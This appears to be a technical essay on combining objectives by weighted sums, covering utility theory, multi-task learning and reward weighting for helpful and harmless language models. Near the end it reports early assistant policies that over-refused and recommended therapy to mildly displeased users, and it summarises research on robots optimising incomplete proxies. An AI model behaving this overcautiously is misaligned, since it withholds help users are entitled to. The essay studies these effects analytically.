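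### A test with two gambles

Suppose a company can choose between two gambles on a response's scores:

- an even chance of (10, 10) or (0, 0)
- an even chance of (10, 0) or (0, 10)

Both gambles give each objective an even chance of 10 or 0, and differ only in whether the two objectives score 10 together. Under any weighted sum with weights that add up to one, both gambles are worth 5, so the company must be indifferent between them. A weighted sum therefore can't represent the preferences of a company that needs responses to be good in both respects, which would prefer the first gamble, or of one that mainly fears a response with no merit at all, which would prefer the second.

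Fishburn's *Independence in Utility Theory with Whole Product Sets* (1965) uses indifference between gambles like these to define independence between objectives, a condition now usually called additive independence. Fishburn proves that the utility of a list of scores is then a sum of separate functions, one for each score. With two objectives the proof is short. For any scores x and y, the chooser is indifferent between an even gamble on (x, y) or (0, 0) and an even gamble on (x, 0) or (0, y). Expected utility is therefore the same for both, so

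u(x, y) = u(x, 0) + u(0, y) − u(0, 0).

The first term on the right depends only on x, and the other two don't depend on x at all.

The test works only for someone who judges each response separately. Both gambles average (5, 5), so someone who cares only about average scores is indifferent between them, whatever their utility function.

Keeney (1975), in *Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, describes a weaker condition, utility independence. It requires only that the chooser's preferences between gambles on one score don't depend on the level at which the other score is fixed. If this holds for both objectives, the utility can be written as

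k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + (1 − k₁ − k₂)u₁u₂,

where u₁ and u₂ are the utilities of the two scores, each scaled from 0 to 1. The constant k₁ is the utility of the best helpfulness combined with the worst harmlessness, and k₂ is the reverse. If the two constants add up to one, the last term disappears and the utility is a sum. If both are 0.3, the first gamble is worth 0.5 and the second only 0.3, because each objective is worth more when the other is also high.

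### Raw scores and transformed scores

Additive independence doesn't guarantee that a person's preferences are a weighted sum of the raw scores. Their utility could instead be the sum of the square roots of the two scores. They would then value both gambles at about 3.16 and pass the test. But they would choose B from the three original responses, and no weighted sum of the raw scores chooses B.

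A second test, which separates the two cases, is whether the chooser is indifferent between a certain helpfulness score of 5 and an even chance of 10 or 0, with harmlessness held fixed. The square-root chooser prefers the certain 5, because its utility is √5, or about 2.24, while the gamble's expected utility is about 1.58. If a chooser passes the first test and is indifferent in every comparison of this kind for both objectives, their utility is a weighted sum of the raw scores. Anyone who passes only the first test should transform the scores before adding them.

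### Weights that are right at one point

A weighted sum can select the point a chooser likes best even when their exchange rate varies, if the achievable set is convex. Each weight must equal how fast the chooser's utility rises with the corresponding score at that point.

To see why, suppose x is the best achievable point but another achievable point y has a higher weighted sum, using the utility's slopes at x as weights. Because the achievable set is convex, a small step from x towards y is also achievable. For a small enough step, the change in a smooth utility is almost exactly the change in the weighted sum, which is positive. So the step would improve on x, which contradicts the assumption that x is best.

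The converse needs the utility to be quasi-concave, meaning that the points at least as good as any given point form a convex set. Then a point is the best achievable one if it maximises the weighted sum whose weights are the utility's slopes at that point, provided those slopes are not all zero.

Take the quarter circle of radius 10 from the team with diminishing returns, and suppose that the chooser's utility is

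4 × log(helpfulness) + log(harmlessness).

The best point is about (8.9, 4.5). The slopes there are 4/8.9 and 1/4.5, a ratio of 2 to 1, so weights of 2/3 and 1/3 select it. Weights of 0.8 and 0.2, a natural choice for someone who takes the formula to mean that helpfulness matters four times as much, would select (9.7, 2.4), which has too little harmlessness for this chooser.

The right weights depend on the slopes at the best trade-off, which the chooser hasn't found yet. Guessing the weights and then correcting them doesn't always help. If the team starts with equal weights, it gets (7.1, 7.1), where the slopes are in the ratio 4 to 1. Using those slopes as the new weights gives (9.7, 2.4), where the slopes are equal, so the team returns to equal weights and the cycle repeats forever. Moving the weights only halfway each time works better here, taking the weight on helpfulness from 0.5 to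 0.65 and then to about 0.67.

On a straight frontier, the right weights exist but don't single out the best point. If the scores always add up to 10, the same chooser's best point is (8, 2), where the slopes are equal. The right weights are then equal, so every point on the frontier has the same weighted sum. If the achievable set isn't convex, the right weights may not exist, as with B.

### Harsanyi's theorem

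The best-known argument that preferences should be a weighted sum comes from ethics, where the objectives are the utilities of different people. John Harsanyi published it in 1955. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, set out a version with three premises:

1. Each person's evaluation of uncertain prospects follows expected utility theory.
2. The moral evaluation of prospects also follows expected utility theory.
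3. If one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good morally, and if it is also better for someone, it is morally better. This is the ex-ante Pareto principle.

It follows that one prospect is morally better than another exactly when it has a higher weighted sum of people's expected utilities, with positive weights.

This is a condensed version of Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's proof for two people, Ann and Bob, whose utilities are each scaled from 0 to 1. Let W(a, b) be the moral utility of an outcome that gives Ann a utility of a and Bob a utility of b, with W(0, 0) = 0. One gamble has a 50/50 chance of (a, b) or (0, 0), and another has a 50/50 chance of (a, 0) or (0, b). Both give Ann an expected utility of a/2 and Bob an expected utility of b/2, so by the third premise they are equally good. Therefore W(a, b) = W(a, 0) + W(0, b).

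Now compare (a, 0) for certain with a gamble that gives (1, 0) with probability a and (0, 0) otherwise. The two are equally good for Ann, and Bob gets 0 in any case, so they are morally equal and W(a, 0) = a × W(1, 0). The same reasoning applies to Bob, so

W(a, b) = W(1, 0) × a + W(0, 1) × b.

The first comparison is the additive-independence test, but the indifference that Fishburn had to assume follows here from the Pareto principle. The second comparison rules out transformations such as square roots, because each person's utility scale already includes their attitude to risk.

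The proof assumes that any outcome for Ann can occur together with any outcome for Bob. According to Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, Harsanyi relied on this assumption without stating it until 1992. Other proofs don't need the assumption, but without it more than one set of weights may fit. In 1955 Harsanyi used a weaker Pareto principle, which applied only when two prospects were equally good for each person, so his original theorem allowed zero or negative weights.

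The same mathematics applies to helpfulness and harmlessness. If a chooser follows expected utility theory and always prefers a gamble with higher average scores in both objectives, their utility must be a weighted sum of the raw scores. A company that prefers B to a coin toss between A and C rejects the second condition. It can do so if it cares about each response and not only about averages. Some philosophers reject the Pareto principle, the equivalent condition for people, on similar grounds. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk cite several who accept it when outcomes are certain but not when they are uncertain.

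### Fair lotteries

Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that Harsanyi's theorem leaves no room for fairness in how a decision is made. Suppose Ann and Bob both need a medicine and there is only one dose. Giving it to Ann yields utilities of (1, 0) and giving it to Bob yields (0, 1). With equal weights, both outcomes total 1, and so does a coin toss between them. Yet many people think the toss is better than handing the dose to Ann, because it gives Bob a fair chance. Their view conflicts with the second premise, since in expected utility theory a gamble between two equally good outcomes is as good as either of them. Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, notes that Sen developed this line of criticism in 1970 and that Harsanyi responded to it in 1975.

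One reply is that the example leaves too much out of its description of the outcomes. For Bob, losing a fair toss is different from being passed over. If the utilities include this difference, or if fairness counts as a further objective, the toss can have a higher total without violating any axiom. But this makes the theorem less informative, because almost any preference fits the axioms if the description of an outcome can include how it came about.

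Another reply is that if Ann wins the toss, the planner must again choose between giving her the dose and tossing a coin. Someone who thinks a toss is always better than giving her the dose should then toss again, and never hand it over. Diamond's defenders can answer that Bob has already had his chance. That seems right, but it means that the value of an outcome depends on its history, which is close to the first reply.

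### What the utilities measure

Sen raised a different objection, which became better known after Weymark surveyed the debate in 1991. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, summarises it as the claim that Harsanyi never connected his utilities to well-being. Harsanyi's utilities describe how people rank gambles. Utilitarians want to add up how well people's lives go, and the theorem doesn't show that Harsanyi's utilities measure this.

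Suppose that everyone's utility is the square root of their well-being. Two people with 5 units of well-being each then have a total utility of 4.47, while one person with 10 and another with none have 3.16. Maximising total utility would therefore favour equality, whereas utilitarianism is indifferent because total well-being is 10 in both cases. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk accept that Sen is right about this, but they still think the theorem is significant because it ties the correct attitude to risk to the correct attitude to inequality. On their view, if people should be neutral about gambles with their own well-being, the utilitarian sum is correct, and if they should be cautious, the worse off deserve priority.

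The missing step is therefore an argument for neutrality about risk. John Broome, who did much to popularise the theorem among philosophers, finds this neutrality implausible at first sight, because it makes taking a double-or-nothing bet on one's whole well-being exactly as good as refusing it. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk suggest an indirect argument. If well-being is comparable between people and it doesn't matter who has which level, the theorem requires everyone to have the same attitude to risk, and neutrality stands out because it is symmetrical.

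Broome and Greaves reply more radically that well-being may have no definite quantities of its own. People can say that one life is better than another without being able to say by how much. If well-being has no such quantities, the utilities can define them, and the sum is then utilitarian by definition. How convincing this is depends on whether other ways of measuring differences in well-being have an equal claim to define the quantities. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk list six, including how many years in one state of health are as good as one year in another. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2016) thought that Sen's critique had received too little formal analysis and tried to answer it by adding assumptions to the theorem.

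Sen's point applies to a weighted sum of grades. Even if a company's preferences are a sum of utilities, a grader's marks from 0 to 10 needn't be those utilities.

### Units, ranges and swing weights

A weight is meaningful only relative to the units of the score it multiplies. If an engineer measures a bridge's mass in kilograms instead of tonnes, every figure is a thousand times larger, so the weight on mass must be a thousand times smaller to leave the choice unchanged. In neural network training, the scale of a loss also affects its gradients.

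A common remedy is to rescale each objective so that the worst available value is 0 and the best is 1. But the weight on a rescaled objective depends on the range, because it measures the value of going from the worst to the best, as Keeney's constants do. Knowing that "rigidity matters more than lightness" is therefore not enough to set the weights without also knowing how much of each is being compared.

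Swing weighting builds the ranges into the question. Suppose that the designs for a bridge weigh between 400 and 500 tonnes and sag by between 10 and 30 millimetres under load. The engineer goes through the following steps:

1. Imagine a design that is worst in every objective, at 500 tonnes and 30 millimetres.
2. Choose the objective to improve first, from worst to best, and give that swing 100 points. Say that this is the sag.
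3. Rate the other swings against it. Say that saving 100 tonnes is worth 60 points.
4. Divide by the total, which gives weights of 0.625 for sag and 0.375 for mass.

If value rises evenly within each range, these weights make one millimetre of sag worth about 8.3 tonnes. The engineer can check whether that figure is sensible.

Now suppose a new design weighs only 300 tonnes, which doubles the range of masses to 200 tonnes. If the engineer rescales the scores but keeps the old weights, a millimetre of sag becomes worth about 16.7 tonnes, even though the engineer's preferences haven't changed. To keep the original exchange rate, the swing in mass must now get 120 points, so the weights become about 0.45 for sag and 0.55 for mass.

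Engineers who build learning agents often set the weights by trial and error. Hayes and colleagues describe a cycle of choosing rewards and penalties, training the agent, observing it, and adjusting the numbers until its behaviour is acceptable. They object that this tries only some of the possible weights, so the result may be far from the best available, and that it leaves engineers to make trade-offs that somebody else should make, such as a government that manages a reservoir. The effect of a weight is also hard to predict. On the quarter circle, going from equal weights to a ratio of 2 to 1 in favour of helpfulness raises helpfulness by only 26%.

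### Learning the weights from questions

An analyst can infer the chooser's weights by asking them to compare options, instead of asking for the weights directly. If the chooser prefers a response scoring (6, 6) to one scoring (10, 0), the weight on helpfulness can't be above 0.6. Each answer rules out some of the possible weights, and the analyst can stop asking once the remaining weights all lead to the same choice.

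Benabbou, Leroy and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Preference Elicitation with Local Search and Greedy Search for Matroid Optimization*, apply this to the greedy algorithm. Each greedy step depends only on which remaining element is most valuable, so their version asks the chooser questions until this is clear. They measure the remaining uncertainty by regret, the most the chooser could lose from a pick under any weights that fit the answers so far. If a basis has r elements and each pick has a regret of at most δ/r, the final basis falls short of the best by at most δ.

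In one example, the task is to choose which of eight jobs to complete by their deadlines. Each job has scores for three objectives, and the chooser's true weights are 6/9, 2/9 and 1/9. The algorithm first asks the chooser to compare jobs scoring (8, 7, 1) and (6, 8, 8). The chooser prefers the first, which settles three of the four picks. One more question settles the last pick, so the algorithm finds the best set of jobs without learning the exact weights.

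Larger problems take more questions. When the task was to choose 25 items out of 50 with six objectives, the greedy algorithm needed about 100 questions to be certain of the best set. A second algorithm, which starts with a complete set and improves it by exchanges, needed 46. Allowing a regret of up to 20% of its initial value cut these numbers to 37 and 29, and the sets were still within about 0.01% of the best on average. But these tests used a simulated chooser that always answered consistently and whose preferences were a weighted sum. A person would tire and make mistakes, and Benabbou and colleagues leave noisy answers to later work.

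The chooser's answers may reveal that their preferences aren't a weighted sum. Preferring B at (4, 4) to A at (10, 0) requires a helpfulness weight of at most 0.4, and preferring B to C at (0, 10) requires a weight of at least 0.6, so no weight fits both answers. This contradiction is useful if the software reports it rather than treating one answer as a mistake. It might go undetected if the questions are only about single elements of a matroid, because the chooser never sees an unsupported set.

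Keeney reports some older attempts to elicit people's preferences without assuming a sum. Yntema and Klem had twenty US Air Force pilots judge the safety of landing situations that differed in cloud ceiling, visibility and remaining fuel. They fitted a utility function to each pilot with terms for how the factors interact, compared its predictions with the pilot's choices between forty pairs of situations, and found the results satisfactory. Keeney himself worked with the nurse who ordered blood for a hospital in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and had to balance shortages against blood that went out of date. He confirmed utility independence before choosing the form of her utility function. Checking the form first takes more work than asking for weights, but it can show that a sum is wrong before anyone relies on it.

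### Objectives left out of the sum

Leaving an objective out of the sum is the same as giving it a weight of zero. If the team in the quarter-circle example leaves out harmlessness, it spends all 100 hours on helpfulness and ends at (10, 0).

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies this problem in general. A person's utility rises with each of several attributes of the world, which compete for limited resources. A robot gradually improves a proxy, a substitute goal that rises with some of the attributes and does not depend on the rest. If this process converges, every attribute left out of the proxy ends at its lowest possible value, because anything higher would use resources that could improve the proxy.

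One of their examples is a content recommendation system. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, and their utility is the sum of the four scores. The squares of the scores can add up to at most 100, so the highest possible total is 20, with a score of 5 for each. Suppose that no score can be negative and that the system maximises only the sum of the first two. Those two scores rise to about 7.1 each and the other two fall to zero, for a total of 14.1. If the system had started with scores of (2, 2, 6, 6), which total 16, optimising would have lowered the designers' utility.

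The loss is limited here because the ignored scores can't fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that optimising a proxy that omits any attribute eventually drives utility below any chosen level, under two conditions. First, moving far enough in any direction must make the state of the world either impossible or unacceptable, however low the standard. Second, at least one ignored attribute must be able to fall far enough.

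The first condition can fail when exchange rates are constant. Suppose utility is the sum of two scores, and the resources allow any split that adds up to 10. A robot that maximises only the first score then leaves the total at 10, however far the second falls. The condition can hold if utility has diminishing returns, or if each extra point of a score takes more resources than the last. The model also assumes that every attribute uses up shared resources. An omitted quality that improves along with the proxy, as clarity might with helpfulness, could be unharmed.

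Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. The robot could leave all the ignored attributes as they are, so that any gain in a suitable proxy is a real gain. This is hard when nobody has a full list of what to leave alone. Alternatively, the person could keep revising the proxy, using each attribute's sensitivity, which is the slope of the utility divided by the slope of the resource cost. On the quarter circle, with the logarithmic utility from earlier, the sensitivities at (7.1, 7.1) are 0.04 for helpfulness and 0.01 for harmlessness, so resources should move towards helpfulness.

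If the robot can hold the other attributes fixed, and the person repeatedly has it trade the least sensitive attribute for the most sensitive one, the process converges to the best state. The proof requires a concave utility and a convex resource constraint. At the best state all the sensitivities are equal; at (8.9, 4.5), both are 0.025. The person doesn't need to know the final weights in advance, but must know the slopes of their own utility at every step and revise the proxy before the robot has moved too far.

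## Weighted losses in neural networks

Multi-task learning trains one neural network to do several tasks, such as labelling the objects in a street photograph and estimating their distances. Each task has a loss, which measures the network's error, so the objective to maximise is minus the loss. The usual method is to minimise a weighted sum of the losses, which is the same as maximising a weighted sum of the objectives. This can fail because no weights select the network that the chooser wants, or because training doesn't find the network that the weights select.

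### Limited capacity and imperfect training

The achievable set is convex when an agent can use any randomised policy. But a network can produce only the outputs that some setting of its parameters gives, and averaging the parameters of two networks doesn't average their outputs.

Suppose a tiny network multiplies its input x by w and then by a, so that it predicts a × w × x. If the right answer is x, the network is perfect when both parameters are 1, and also when both are −1. Averaging these two settings makes both parameters 0, and the network then predicts 0 for every input. The loss is therefore not a convex function of the parameters, so the usual argument for a convex downward closure doesn't apply. The downward closure may still be convex, as it is for some quadratic objectives, but this depends on what the network can represent.

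Gradient descent changes the parameters in small steps, each in the direction that reduces the weighted sum fastest. It stops at a stationary point, where the gradient of the weighted sum is zero. In the tiny network, setting both parameters to 0 gives a stationary point, because changing either one alone leaves every prediction at 0, but the loss there is far from its minimum. The theorem that positive weights give a Pareto optimal option applies to the network that minimises the weighted sum, which training may not find.

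### Conflicting gradients

Two tasks have conflicting gradients when the inner product of their gradients is negative, meaning the angle between them is more than 90 degrees. In that case, a small gradient descent step on one task's loss raises the other's.

For example, suppose a network has two parameters and its two losses have gradients (10, 0) and (−1, 2). With equal weights, the average gradient is (4.5, 1). A gradient descent step with a learning rate of 0.01 lowers the first loss by about 0.45 and raises the second by about 0.025.

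Multiple-gradient descent, which Désidéri published in 2012, tries to lower every loss at each step. It finds the shortest weighted average of the gradients, using non-negative weights that add up to one, and moves in the opposite direction. In the example, the weights are 0.12 and 0.88, and the average is (0.32, 1.76). Moving against it by 0.01 times its length lowers both losses by about 0.032. The step works because every gradient has a positive inner product with the shortest average. If one didn't, giving that gradient more weight would make the average shorter.

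The method stops when the shortest average is zero. Such a point is Pareto stationary, meaning that no direction reduces all the losses at once. Every Pareto optimal point is Pareto stationary, but a Pareto stationary point may not be Pareto optimal if the losses aren't convex.

*In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) points out that multiple-gradient descent can stop at more points than ordinary training on the sum of the losses. If the gradients of two losses are (10, 0) and (−1, 0), weights of 1/11 and 10/11 make their weighted average zero, so the method stops. Training on the sum continues because it can lower the first loss much more than it raises the second. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much the chooser will let the second loss rise for a given fall in the first, and multiple-gradient descent has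 no setting for this.

Researchers have proposed many other specialised multi-task optimisers. Gradient surgery, for instance, removes the part of each task's gradient that conflicts with another's. Impartial multi-task learning chooses a step that makes the same angle with every task's gradient. Most of these methods need a separate gradient for each task, which slows training.

### Networks that are too narrow

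In *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning*, Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023) studied a network with two linear layers, which is simple enough to show exactly when no choice of weights on the losses reaches a trade-off. The first layer turns the input into q numbers, where q is the hidden width, and all k tasks share these numbers. The second layer computes each task's prediction as its own weighted sum of them. The tasks have the same inputs, and the loss is the squared error.

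If q is at least k, the shared layer can represent every task's best linear prediction. One network is then best at every task, and any positive weights select it. Hu and colleagues prove a similar result for a non-linear network with a hidden width of n × k, where n is the number of training examples. Such a network can fit every example of every task. This concerns errors on the training data and doesn't guarantee good predictions on new data.

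If q is smaller than k, the tasks compete for space. When q is 1, they all share a single number, and designing the network amounts to choosing a direction s of length one. The objective for task i is then

(ŷᵢ · s)²,

where ŷᵢ is the list of the task's best linear predictions. A higher score means that the network reproduces more of ŷᵢ.

Before squaring, the possible lists of k inner products form the surface of an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere. Squaring discards the signs of the inner products, which folds the ellipsoid into 2^(k − 1) surfaces that can cross one another. To select a point on a smooth surface, the weights have to match the surface's slope there, as on the quarter circle. Where two surfaces with different slopes cross, no weights can match both, so a weighted sum can't select that point. Hu and colleagues call this gradient disagreement.

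In their three-task illustration, each ŷᵢ has a length of about 1 and the angle between any two is about 116 degrees. The available scores include:

- (0.96, 0.24, 0.24)
- (0.24, 0.96, 0.24)
- (0.24, 0.24, 0.96)
- (0.69, 0.28, 0.28)

No network of this width has a higher worst-task score than the fourth, because two of the three inner products always have the same sign (or one is zero), and their absolute values can't average more than about 0.53, the square root of 0.28. The fourth network is therefore Pareto optimal. But choosing the first network with probability ¾ and the second and third with probability ⅛ each gives average scores of (0.78, 0.33, 0.33), so no weights select the fourth.

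Hu and colleagues identify the network with three equal scores as the missed optimum. But by their numbers it scores only about 0.22 on each task, so the first network dominates it. The fourth network shows that their conclusion still holds.

They also give a condition for weights to reach the whole frontier when q is 1. It must be possible to reverse the signs of some of the ŷᵢ so that no two have a negative inner product. When q is k − 1, the same test applies to the entries of the inverse of the matrix of inner products. The condition is always sufficient, but the proof that it is necessary uses two technical assumptions about the frontier, except when there are three tasks. The question remains open for values of q between 1 and k − 1.

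Two tasks always pass, because reversing one sign is enough. With three tasks, each reversal changes the signs of two inner products, so if all three start out negative, at least one stays negative. If each pair of tasks were equally likely to have a positive or negative inner product, independently of the others, three tasks would pass half the time and five tasks one time in 64. Real tasks may pass more often, since people usually combine related tasks.

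### A robot arm and a randomised network

Hu and colleagues tested their theory on SARCOS, a dataset for predicting a robot's torques from its positions, velocities and accelerations. They chose three torques that fail the condition and a network with a hidden width of 1. For each of 100,000 random sets of loss weights, they calculated the best network exactly, so poor training can't explain any gaps in the results. The results clustered near the corners of the frontier and along parts of its edges, where the network predicts only one or two of the torques well.

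Multiple-gradient descent found more balanced networks in the empty centre. Hu and colleagues ran it and a faster variant from 300 random starting points each, and discarded runs with a large error on any torque. The remaining solutions, 198 and 240 respectively, were consistently balanced. The team describes them as Pareto optimal, although the method guarantees only Pareto stationarity.

Their remedy for weighted sums is a randomised network, which uses one trained network with probability t and another otherwise. Like the lotteries between A and C, this makes the downward closure convex, so weights can reach the whole frontier. On the robot data, mixing pairs of networks filled the gap in the centre. The mixtures also dominated the solutions from multiple-gradient descent, whose advantage therefore depends on ruling out randomisation.

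Averaging the two networks' predictions would do at least as well as choosing between them at random, because squared error is a convex function of the prediction. The average of two networks of width 1 is itself a network of width 2, so in this setting using a slightly larger network is better than choosing at random.

### The dispute over specialised optimisers

Two studies from 2022 found little benefit from specialised optimisers in realistic, non-linear networks. Kurin and colleagues compared them with the plain sum of the losses, combined with standard ways to prevent overfitting, such as stopping early and penalising large parameters. On three image datasets and a set of simulated robot tasks, no specialised method was consistently better, and several were much slower. Gradient surgery took about 35 times as long as the plain sum on CelebA, an image dataset with 40 tasks. With 50 robot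 tasks, the plain sum took about 15 hours, while three specialised methods took more than a week.

Kurin and colleagues suggest that specialised methods help partly because they do not fully minimise the training loss, which reduces overfitting. Multiple-gradient descent, for example, stops when the gradients oppose each other. Techniques that need less computation can also reduce overfitting.

In *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) also tuned the weights. They trained models to translate from English into two languages and varied the share of French examples from 10% to 90%, which has the same effect as changing the weights. When the target languages were French and Chinese, the results of every specialised method fell on the curve produced by this sweep. In most runs, the specialised methods barely changed their weights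 during training.

Computing a gradient for each task slowed training from about 12 steps a second to 5. Xin and colleagues used the same computing time to train a model with four times as many layers. The deeper model improved the whole trade-off curve, which none of the specialised methods did.

They also warn that careless tuning can create false gains. Searching only three widely spaced learning rates caused six to seven times as much variation in the results as changing the random seed.

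The experiment with French and Romanian shows that a trade-off in training need not exist on new data. French had about 41 million training examples and Romanian only 610,000. The training losses traded off against each other as usual, but on new text a split of roughly 30 to 70 was best for both languages. The specialised methods settled near equal weights and did worse.

All of this is consistent with Hu and colleagues' results. In Hu and colleagues' model, two tasks always pass the test, so Xin and colleagues' two-language experiments couldn't have revealed the failure even if it also occurs in large networks. Kurin and colleagues used up to 50 tasks, but they mostly compared average performance. A trade-off that no weights select can't have the highest average, so that comparison would reveal little about the trade-offs a weighted sum misses.

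### Harder combinations of tasks

Gama and Grassi (2025), in *Uniform Loss vs. Specialized Optimization*, asked whether the earlier benchmarks were too easy. They compared equal weights with specialised methods, including several newer ones, and tuned each method's settings. They measured the average percentage change in performance compared with training a separate network for each task.

The first experiments used images of two overlapping digits. When the tasks were to classify both digits or to reconstruct both, equal weights did about as well as the specialised methods, even though sharing a network lowered reconstruction performance by about 20%. The two tasks were so similar that the specialised methods nearly always produced weights close to 0.5.

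Next, they made a street-scene problem harder one step at a time. The first version had two tasks: assigning each pixel to one of seven classes and estimating disparity, which is related to distance. Impartial multi-task learning had no clear advantage over equal weights, even with a smaller network. An advantage appeared when they added a third task, separating individual objects, and it grew considerably when they raised the number of classes to 19.

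| Problem | Equal weights | Best specialised method | Fixed weights from a specialised method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify one digit, reconstruct the other | −9.0% | −2.1% | −3.3% |
| Street scenes, three tasks, 19 classes | −5.3% | +0.6% | +0.1% |
| Eleven properties of molecules | −135.7% | −53.6% | −53.7% |

For the last column, Gama and Grassi took the weights that a specialised method had reached by the end of training and held them constant in a new run. This recovered most of the gain on the digits and nearly all of it on the other two problems. The specialised methods therefore seem to have done better mainly because they found better weights, not because they reached trade-offs that no choice of weights could produce.

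Fixed weights were less reliable, though. On the molecules, one set of weights gave results ranging from about −50% to −95% across runs. Two specialised methods failed to train properly there, and a third scored −186.9%, worse than equal weights. Most of the street-scene and molecule results come from only about three runs each.

The angles between the gradients give some indication of when equal weights will perform poorly. Gama and Grassi measured the cosine of the angle between each task's gradient and the average gradient, which is 1 when the two point the same way. It was about 0.7 on the problems where equal weights were competitive, 0.45 on the harder street scenes and 0.3 on the molecules.

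### Finding weights in a single run

Trying every combination of weights soon becomes impractical, since five candidate values for each of eleven tasks give almost 49 million combinations. In *AutoScale*, Yang, Ikemura and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of good weights that are visible during training. They compared 19 sets of fixed weights and found that the better ones gave the tasks gradients of similar length and losses of similar size. The angles between gradients did not help in choosing weights, because multiplying a loss by a weight changes the length of its gradient but not its direction.

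Their method, AutoScale, divides one training run into two phases:

1. In the first phase, it records the losses and gradients over short periods. After each period it calculates the weights that would have best met a chosen criterion, such as gradients of equal length, and uses them for the next period.
2. It then averages the last few sets of weights and keeps the result fixed for the rest of training.

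Good weights can make a large difference. On a street-scene problem with three tasks, equal weights were on average 10.6% worse than separate networks, while the best of 20 sets of weights was 1.4% better. Yang and colleagues report that AutoScale, which doesn't require trying many sets of weights, performs better than existing methods. However, the link between balanced gradients and good weights is a correlation, and their measure of performance counts every task equally. Someone who cares more about one task would need different weights, which they can't find by balancing gradients.

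### The scale of the losses

The effect of equal weights depends on the units of the losses, as with any other score. For example, summing the errors over an image instead of averaging them can make a loss thousands of times larger. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SIMS*, note that multiplying a loss by a positive constant never changes which networks are Pareto optimal, but can change which one training finds.

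They tested this on an artificial problem with two tasks, first making one loss ten times larger and then the other. Each time, the solutions found with equal weights and with the smoothed Chebyshev method drifted towards the task with the larger loss. A mismatch of this size isn't always harmful. In one of Kurin and colleagues' street-scene experiments, one loss was about ten times the other, and equal weights still performed as well as the specialised methods.

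Chen and colleagues propose a scalarisation that doesn't depend on the scale. For a network with parameters θ, it asks how much another network, with parameters θ′, could improve every task at once:

u(θ) = max over θ′ of min over i of [log Lᵢ(θ) − log Lᵢ(θ′)],

where Lᵢ is the loss for task i. Multiplying a loss by ten adds log 10 to both terms in the bracket, so the change cancels out. Halving a loss counts the same whether it falls from 10 to 5 or from 0.1 to 0.05. Chen and colleagues prove that, apart from constants that don't affect the result, the logarithm is the only increasing transformation that makes this scalarisation independent of scale.

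Training minimises a smoothed version of u. Scale independence alone doesn't make training reliable, since another scale-independent method got stuck away from the frontier in the same test. Every weakly Pareto optimal network has u = 0, so minimising u doesn't favour one trade-off over another. The trade-off that training reaches depends on where it starts and the path it takes.

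## What a weighted sum of helpfulness and harmlessness rewards trains a model to do

Developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback to make language models helpful and harmless. In this method, a policy learns to write responses that a reward model scores highly. Zhong, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Panacea*, describe a version with several objectives. For helpfulness and harmlessness, it has four steps:

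1. Labellers compare two responses to the same request and record which is more helpful and, separately, which is more harmless.
2. The developer trains one reward model on each set of labels.
3. The developer chooses a weight w and gives each response a reward of w × helpfulness + (1 − w) × harmlessness.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to raise the average reward minus a KL penalty, which grows as the policy departs from a reference policy. The reference is usually the model as it was before this stage.

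The reward models typically turn comparisons into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a labeller prefers response y to response z is

1 / (1 + exp(r(z) − r(y))),

where r is the score. A lead of 2 points means that labellers prefer y about 88% of the time, and a lead of 4 points means about 98%. Only differences between responses to the same request affect these predictions, so the comparisons leave the zero point of each scale undetermined. Zhong and colleagues prove that this doesn't matter when adding rewards, because a constant added to every response to a request doesn't change the best policy.

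### Weights that nobody chose

Many developers ask labellers only which response is better overall, without collecting separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. Each labeller then has to decide how to weigh the two. Zhong and colleagues analyse this case, assuming that labellers agree on how helpful and how harmless each response is but weigh the two qualities differently. They conclude that training uses the average of the labellers' weights, with each labeller counting in proportion to their share of the data.

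If half the labels come from people who give helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and half from people who give it 0.3, the average weight is 0.5. The first group would choose A, full compliance at (10, 0), and the second would choose C, refusal at (0, 10). At a weight of 0.5 these two responses tie, although neither group rates them equally.

The proof averages the labellers' rewards, but a reward model trained on pooled comparisons averages their choices, which can give a different answer. Suppose the two groups' weights are 0.7 and 0.5. The first group scores A 4 points above C, so it chooses A about 98% of the time. The second group is indifferent. The pooled labels favour A about 74% of the time, which corresponds to a lead of 1.05 points. That lead implies a weight of about 0.55, which is lower than the average weight of 0.6. In this comparison, the group with the stronger preference has less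 influence than its share of the data suggests.

For their helpful and harmless assistant, Bai and colleagues (2022) labelled the two qualities separately but trained a single preference model (their term for a reward model) on all the data. They began with 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons. Later rounds added 74,000 for helpfulness and only 2,000 for harmlessness, so the share of harmlessness data fell from 49% to 27%.

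This probably changed the trade-off less than the figures suggest. When the team multiplied the loss on harmlessness data by ten, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in a model with 13 million parameters but by only 1.5% in one with 52 billion. Bai and colleagues suggest that the preference model may first identify the type of request and then score the response accordingly. A large model that can distinguish the two types can fit both sets of labels, so their proportions matter mainly for requests that could be either type.

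The mix of requests in the reinforcement learning stage also affected the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness. Early policies gave exaggerated responses to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues think these policies had over-optimised harmlessness and under-optimised helpfulness, because learning to say "I can't answer that" is easier than learning to be useful. They partly solved the problem by training on a larger share of helpfulness requests, which in effect gave helpfulness more weight without changing the reward for each response.

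### The policy that maximises the reward

For a single request, let r(y) be the weighted reward of response y, π(y) the probability that the policy sends it, and π₀(y) its probability under the reference policy. Training aims to maximise

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y)),

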